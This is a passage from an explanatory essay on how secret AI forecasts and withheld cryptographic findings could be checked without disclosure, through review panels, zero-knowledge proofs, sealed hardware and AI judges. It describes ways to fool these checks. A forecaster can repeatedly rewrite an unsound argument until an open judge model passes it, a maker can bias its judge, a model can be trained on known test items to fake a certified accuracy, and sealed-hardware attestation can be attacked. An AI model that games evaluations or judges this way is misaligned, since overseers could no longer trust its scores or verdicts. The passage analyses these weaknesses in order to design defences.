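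Anthropic handled the lattice attack much better. Matishak and Martin report that the company gave the results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing them. The group's assessment appeared within days, and anyone who doubts it can read the papers. By 6 December no outside panel had published an assessment of the secret discoveries. Such a panel could read the mathematics in confidence and publish only how much computing power an attack would need, perhaps as one of a few broad ranges agreed in advance. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the weaknesses only weaken some mathematical assumptions or break the systems completely.

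The warning also revealed to rivals that there was something to find. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a news report that OpenAI's research chief had told staff to stop using AI on problems that might break cryptography. The report listed factoring, discrete logarithms and lattices, which underlie nearly all the public-key cryptography in use or on the way, so the list revealed little. Schneier expects a pause to help for only a few months, until open models catch up.

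People could sensibly act on the warning even if they thought it was probably wrong. Suppose upgrading a year early costs a company $1 million and being caught with broken encryption would cost it $20 million. The company should upgrade early if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that doing so will prevent the loss. Most organisations had to upgrade eventually, which is why Hurst and Valsorda could disagree about the secret and still give similar advice. A secret forecast of AGI often comes with a request for something far more expensive, such as halting a training run, so the listener needs to be much more confident that the forecast is right.

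Outsiders cannot yet tell how accurate the warnings were. The claim is easier to check than an AI forecast because a competent cryptographer can usually tell whether a proof works by reading it. The companies could also safely publish more once people have replaced the weak systems.

### What went with accuracy

Only the Gujarat experiment can establish cause and effect. The other cases are famous episodes that differ in many ways, so any pattern among them is tentative.

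| Case | Who chose and paid the people with access | Outside check | Public disagreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | Rare | Little | Poor |
| Gujarat, new system | Random choice, central pool | Repeat measurements | Not needed | Much better |
| Canadian forecasts | The government | Scoring after the event | None | Good |
| Iraq estimate | The government | UN inspectors, whom leaders discounted | Mostly removed | Very poor |
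| Ukraine warnings | The government | Satellite photographs, for the troops | Open, among allies | Right about the invasion, wrong about the war |
| FrontierMath | OpenAI, whose model took the test | Later tests by Epoch, with withheld problems | Open, from January 2025 | No sign of cheating |
| Encryption warnings | Companies told the government, which briefed others | None published | Open, but without the evidence | Unknown |

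Checking the evidence again seems to matter most. It also deters false reports, because a reviewer never knows which ones somebody will check. Suppose a reviewer gains G from a false approval that nobody detects and loses L from one that somebody does. If a recheck always detects it and happens with probability r, cheating doesn't pay when

r > G / (G + L)

If a reviewer gains $5,000 in goodwill from a false approval but loses $45,000 in future work when caught, checking slightly more than one report in ten is enough to remove the incentive. Because each recheck risks a leak, it makes sense to recheck only the facts that a secret AI argument depends on.

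Paying reviewers independently removes a motive to lie but doesn't prevent sincere mistakes. The American analysts weren't paid by Iraqi weapons makers, and they were still wrong. Publishing disagreement would have let readers in 2002 see that the centrifuge specialists disagreed with the CIA about centrifuges. It doesn't settle who is right, since the dissenters were right about Iraq's tubes but the doubtful allies were wrong about Ukraine. Jane Doe's reviewers can publish their disagreements at little risk by naming the dissenter's field and describing the step the dissenter rejects in terms too general to reveal Doe's method.

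## Letting software examine the hidden reasoning

Human reviewers can't forget a dangerous argument once they have read it. Software might do better, because it can read the argument, report on it and then erase everything it read.

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't judge what information is worth before seeing it, and has no need to pay for it afterwards. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) shows how this prevents deals. Suppose an invention is worth $1 million with an investor's help but only $400,000 to an inventor working alone. If the inventor explains it before they have a deal, the investor can copy it and pay nothing. So the inventor keeps quiet, and together they miss out on $600,000.

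Jane Doe has much the same problem with her argument about chip design, although she isn't selling it. People can't tell how much it should change their minds until they have read it, and by then she can't take it back.

### Proving a calculation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Jane Doe has coloured a map with 50 borders, using three colours, so that no two neighbouring countries match. She can prove it without showing the map:

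1. She swaps the three colours around at random, for instance turning all the red countries blue, and publishes a separate commitment to each country's colour.
2. A doubter picks one border.
3. She opens the commitments for the two countries on either side, and the doubter checks that their colours differ.

They repeat this many times, with a new random swap each time. If she has no valid colouring, at least one border is wrong, so each round has at least a 1 in 50 chance of exposing her. Her chance of passing 500 rounds is then at most 0.98^500, or about 1 in 24,000. The doubter learns nothing about the map's colouring, because each round shows only two different colours in random order.

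Cryptographers can prove the result of any calculation in a similar way, though they now use much faster methods. Jane Doe could seal a forecasting model and a data file, then prove that running the model on the data gives 60%. This would show that she hadn't made up the number or changed the model since sealing it. It wouldn't show that the data were true or that the model was any good, since a program that always prints "60%" would pass. She also couldn't use this method to prove that two training methods will combine well, because that is a judgement rather than a calculation.

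Proving more facts helps only if the doubter knows which facts to ask for. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift. The seller's product is actually an elephant, but the buyer receives only proof that it can lift 10,000 pounds using very little petrol.

A proof of a model's accuracy can also mislead. Luck and colleagues showed that a company can cheat on such a proof if it knows the test questions. It trains its model on those questions with the correct answers, and on almost identical copies of each question that all have the answer the company wants. One model trained this way scored over 99% on the test but under 30% on new questions of the same kind, even though the cryptography worked correctly. Six of nine published certification schemes were at least partly vulnerable to this attack.

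The proposed remedy is to use test data that are independent of the model and its training. Past AI milestones aren't independent, because every forecaster already knows how they turned out. Future milestones would be, but the forecaster would have to wait for a track record, just as she would without the proof.

### Google's secret circuits

In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support a result that was too dangerous to publish in full. Its researchers had designed more efficient circuits, or sequences of operations, with which a future quantum computer could break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that they kept the circuits secret and published a proof supporting their estimates of the resources the attack would need. A program simulated a central part of the hidden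 design and counted its operations, and the proof showed that the program had run correctly.

But the program had bugs. Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits used them to "prove" that it had an even better circuit, which it didn't (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Google's scientific claims still held, and it fixed the program. Still, a reader who trusts this kind of proof is also trusting the ordinary code around it.

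The proof also covered only part of the argument. Google's estimate that an attack might take as little as nine minutes depends on how fast and reliable future quantum computers will be, which nobody can prove today. An AI forecast would also mix proof and judgement, probably with much more judgement.

*Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that others had matched and beaten Google's hidden circuits by June. Craig Gidney, who worked on the project, wrote that the team had not expected the proofs "to survive the year". The rediscovery supported Google's claim, but the announcement may have helped the rediscoverers by showing how small a circuit could be.

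### An AI reviewer that forgets

An informal argument needs a reader who can understand it, and an AI model could be that reader. In principle, cryptography would let a model process text that stays encrypted throughout. But *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) reports that one such system takes about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of a word), even with a small model. At that speed, a 300-word explanation would take more than a day.

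Sealed hardware is far faster. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that keeps a program and its data in encrypted memory, so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read them. Major cloud companies already rent out such machines. An outsider can check what is running on one through remote attestation, in which the chip signs a report about the program:

report = Sign(H(program), random number)

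H is a hash function, as in a commitment. The outsider chooses the random number, so nobody can reuse an old report. The chip's manufacturer certifies the key that signs the report.

Stephenson and colleagues propose that two AI agents, one for the inventor and one for the investor, bargain inside such a machine. If they agree, the machine releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise it deletes everything. In the example above, the agents would split the extra $600,000 equally, leaving the inventor with $700,000 and the investor with $300,000.

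Jane Doe needs something different, since she wants to release a verdict but never the argument. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, describe a better fit, which they call a trusted capable model environment. The model must keep no memory of what it reads, strict rules must control what goes in and out, and everyone involved must consider the model capable and trustworthy. In January 2025 they wrote that all of this was only partly achievable. Applied to Jane Doe's forecast, their idea might work like this:

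1. She seals her file. She and her doubters agree on a model, a prompt and two permitted answers, "sound" and "not sound".
2. Both sides check the chip's report to make sure the right program and model are running.
3. She sends the file in encrypted form, and the program checks it against her published commitment.
4. The model reads the file and answers. The machine signs the answer together with hashes of the model, prompt and file.
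5. The machine erases its memory.

Duddu and He have built a prototype with most of these pieces, using models small enough to share one graphics card. It was designed to answer questions about private documents without revealing the names, places, dates and contact details in them. With sealed hardware alone, 49% to 100% of the answers to hostile questions revealed protected details, depending on the model and task. After they trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model to check and rewrite the answers, at most 4% did. Signing the reports added less than 0.2% to the running time.

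Those are good results, but a name is much easier to recognise than a dangerous idea. The prototype protected only details that a program had identified in advance, so the true leakage could be higher. Duddu and He also didn't ask it to judge whether an argument was sound.

### Fooling the model

Shumailov and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, as a judge of whether colourings of a thousand random networks were valid, which is the same puzzle as the map. It was right 35% of the time. It accepted only 14% of the valid colourings, and 83% of the colourings it accepted were valid. These figures imply that about 73% of all the colourings were valid, so the model's acceptance of a colouring had a Bayes factor of only about 1.8.

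Current models are far better at mathematics, as First Proof's results show, and could probably find many errors in a proof. They can check much less in an argument about AGI, so a persuasive mistake is harder to spot.

A listener would need to know how often the model approves sound arguments of the relevant kind and how often it approves unsound ones. To measure this, experts could write unpublished technical arguments, plant a serious error in half of them, and count how many sound and flawed arguments the model approves. Old forecasts make a poor test because their outcomes may be in the model's training data.

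A model that did well on this test might still fail against a forecaster who can practise on it. Shumailov and colleagues note that full remote attestation in practice requires open models, and that anyone can search for inputs that fool an open model. A forecaster could therefore keep rewriting an unsound argument in private until it passes, and the public would see only the version that passed.

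The best defence, similar to Luck and colleagues' remedy, is for the forecaster to seal the argument before the two sides draw the reviewing model at random from a long list. She should get only one attempt. This makes it harder to tailor the argument to one model, though some tricks may work on all of them.

The model may also be biased towards its maker's interests. A company that wants investors to believe AGI is near could train its model to judge arguments for that view slightly too generously. The bias could also be unintentional. The chip's report would show that this exact model had read the file, but not that it was fair. Adding models from other companies may not help much, because models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistakes. A panel could include one model and one human sceptic, but then a person would know the secret again.

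### How much a verdict gives away

A series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret, even though each answer reveals at most one bit of information. Suppose a rival knows that Jane Doe's secret is one of 1,000 possible pairs of training methods. Ten questions such as "Is the pair in the first half of this list?" are enough to identify it, because 2^10 = 1,024. A probability given as a whole percentage from 1 to 99 can carry up to 6.6 bits, so a rigged prompt could extract the pair in two answers. Both sides should therefore agree on every question before the model reads anything, and nobody should be able to add more later.

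The time the model takes can also reveal information, because longer answers take longer to write. Duddu and He's prototype therefore makes the model produce the same number of tokens every time.

Sometimes just revealing a "yes" verdict is dangerous, whether it comes from software or a human reviewer, so software can't solve this problem.

Agents that bargain, as in the NDAI proposal, bring another risk because they decide how much to reveal. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested ten models as sellers of inventions and scored how much each disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt indicated an ordinary computer and 0.45 when it merely claimed that the machine was sealed. A passing security check raised the average only to 0.47, and three models disclosed less after one. A failed check cut it to 0.09. The experiment only simulated the sealed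 machine, but it suggests that a false claim of security could lead an agent to reveal more. It would be safer to have an ordinary program verify the chip's report before the agent receives the file.

### When the seal on the hardware breaks

The user of a sealed machine has to trust its manufacturer. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the chipmaker AMD's version, this means trusting that the chip has no backdoors, its keys are well protected and its firmware has no exploitable flaws. AMD's version isn't guaranteed to protect against someone who can physically tamper with the machine.

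Researchers found serious problems with several of these assumptions in 2026. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack through which a dishonest operator of an AMD server could read a sealed machine's memory, or make a malicious program's report describe a harmless one. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that AMD planned to send server makers the full firmware fix in December. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (*DDRop*, 2026) forged reports on Intel's system using brief physical access and about $159 worth of parts. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research in which a user could check a genuine report from an honest machine and then unknowingly send the data to a compromised one.

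Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among machines from different providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If each theft has an independent probability p of detection, and each provider pays a penalty C if anyone is caught, stealing a secret worth ω doesn't pay when

ω ≤ kC × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k

With three providers, a 50% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, this protects secrets worth up to $21 million. That may be plenty for an ordinary invention, but a shortcut to AGI could be worth thousands of times more. An outside hacker also wouldn't pay the penalty.

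If Jane Doe keeps the machine, she could forge a favourable verdict. If a doubter keeps it, the verdict may be honest, but the argument could leak. They could instead buy a computer together, keep it offline, watch it throughout the review and destroy its storage afterwards. This is less convenient than renting a sealed machine in the cloud, but it requires much less trust in a chip that neither of them can inspect.

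### Exams with a hidden answer key

A forecast about a dangerous capability also needs a test of whether AI has acquired it. An exam on making a biological weapon would work, but publishing the answer key would be reckless. Hashmarking, a 2023 proposal, would publish the questions with only hashes of the answers. Experts write the questions, other experts answer them independently, and an auditor keeps the questions whose hashed answers match. A developer can then hash a model's answers and count how many match the published hashes.

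The hashes match only if the answers are identical, so the method suits questions with one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, and can't grade explanations. People can also guess the answers, because anyone checking one must know the salt (the proposal uses the question itself). A deliberately slow hash function slows guessing, but more processors speed it up again. At one guess a minute, trying 10,000 chemical names takes a week on one processor core but ten minutes on 1,000 cores. A language model can shorten the search further by trying the most likely names first.

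Developers can also deliberately overstate or understate their scores. *TRUCE* (2024) proposes running the model and the exam together inside sealed hardware, to hide the questions from the developer and the model from the examiners. The chip's report could then back up the score, subject to the same hardware flaws.

Either kind of exam could resolve a forecast such as "By the end of 2027, a public model will answer 80% of these questions correctly." Jane Doe could publish that forecast without publishing the answers, provided the questions don't reveal to a rival what to look for.
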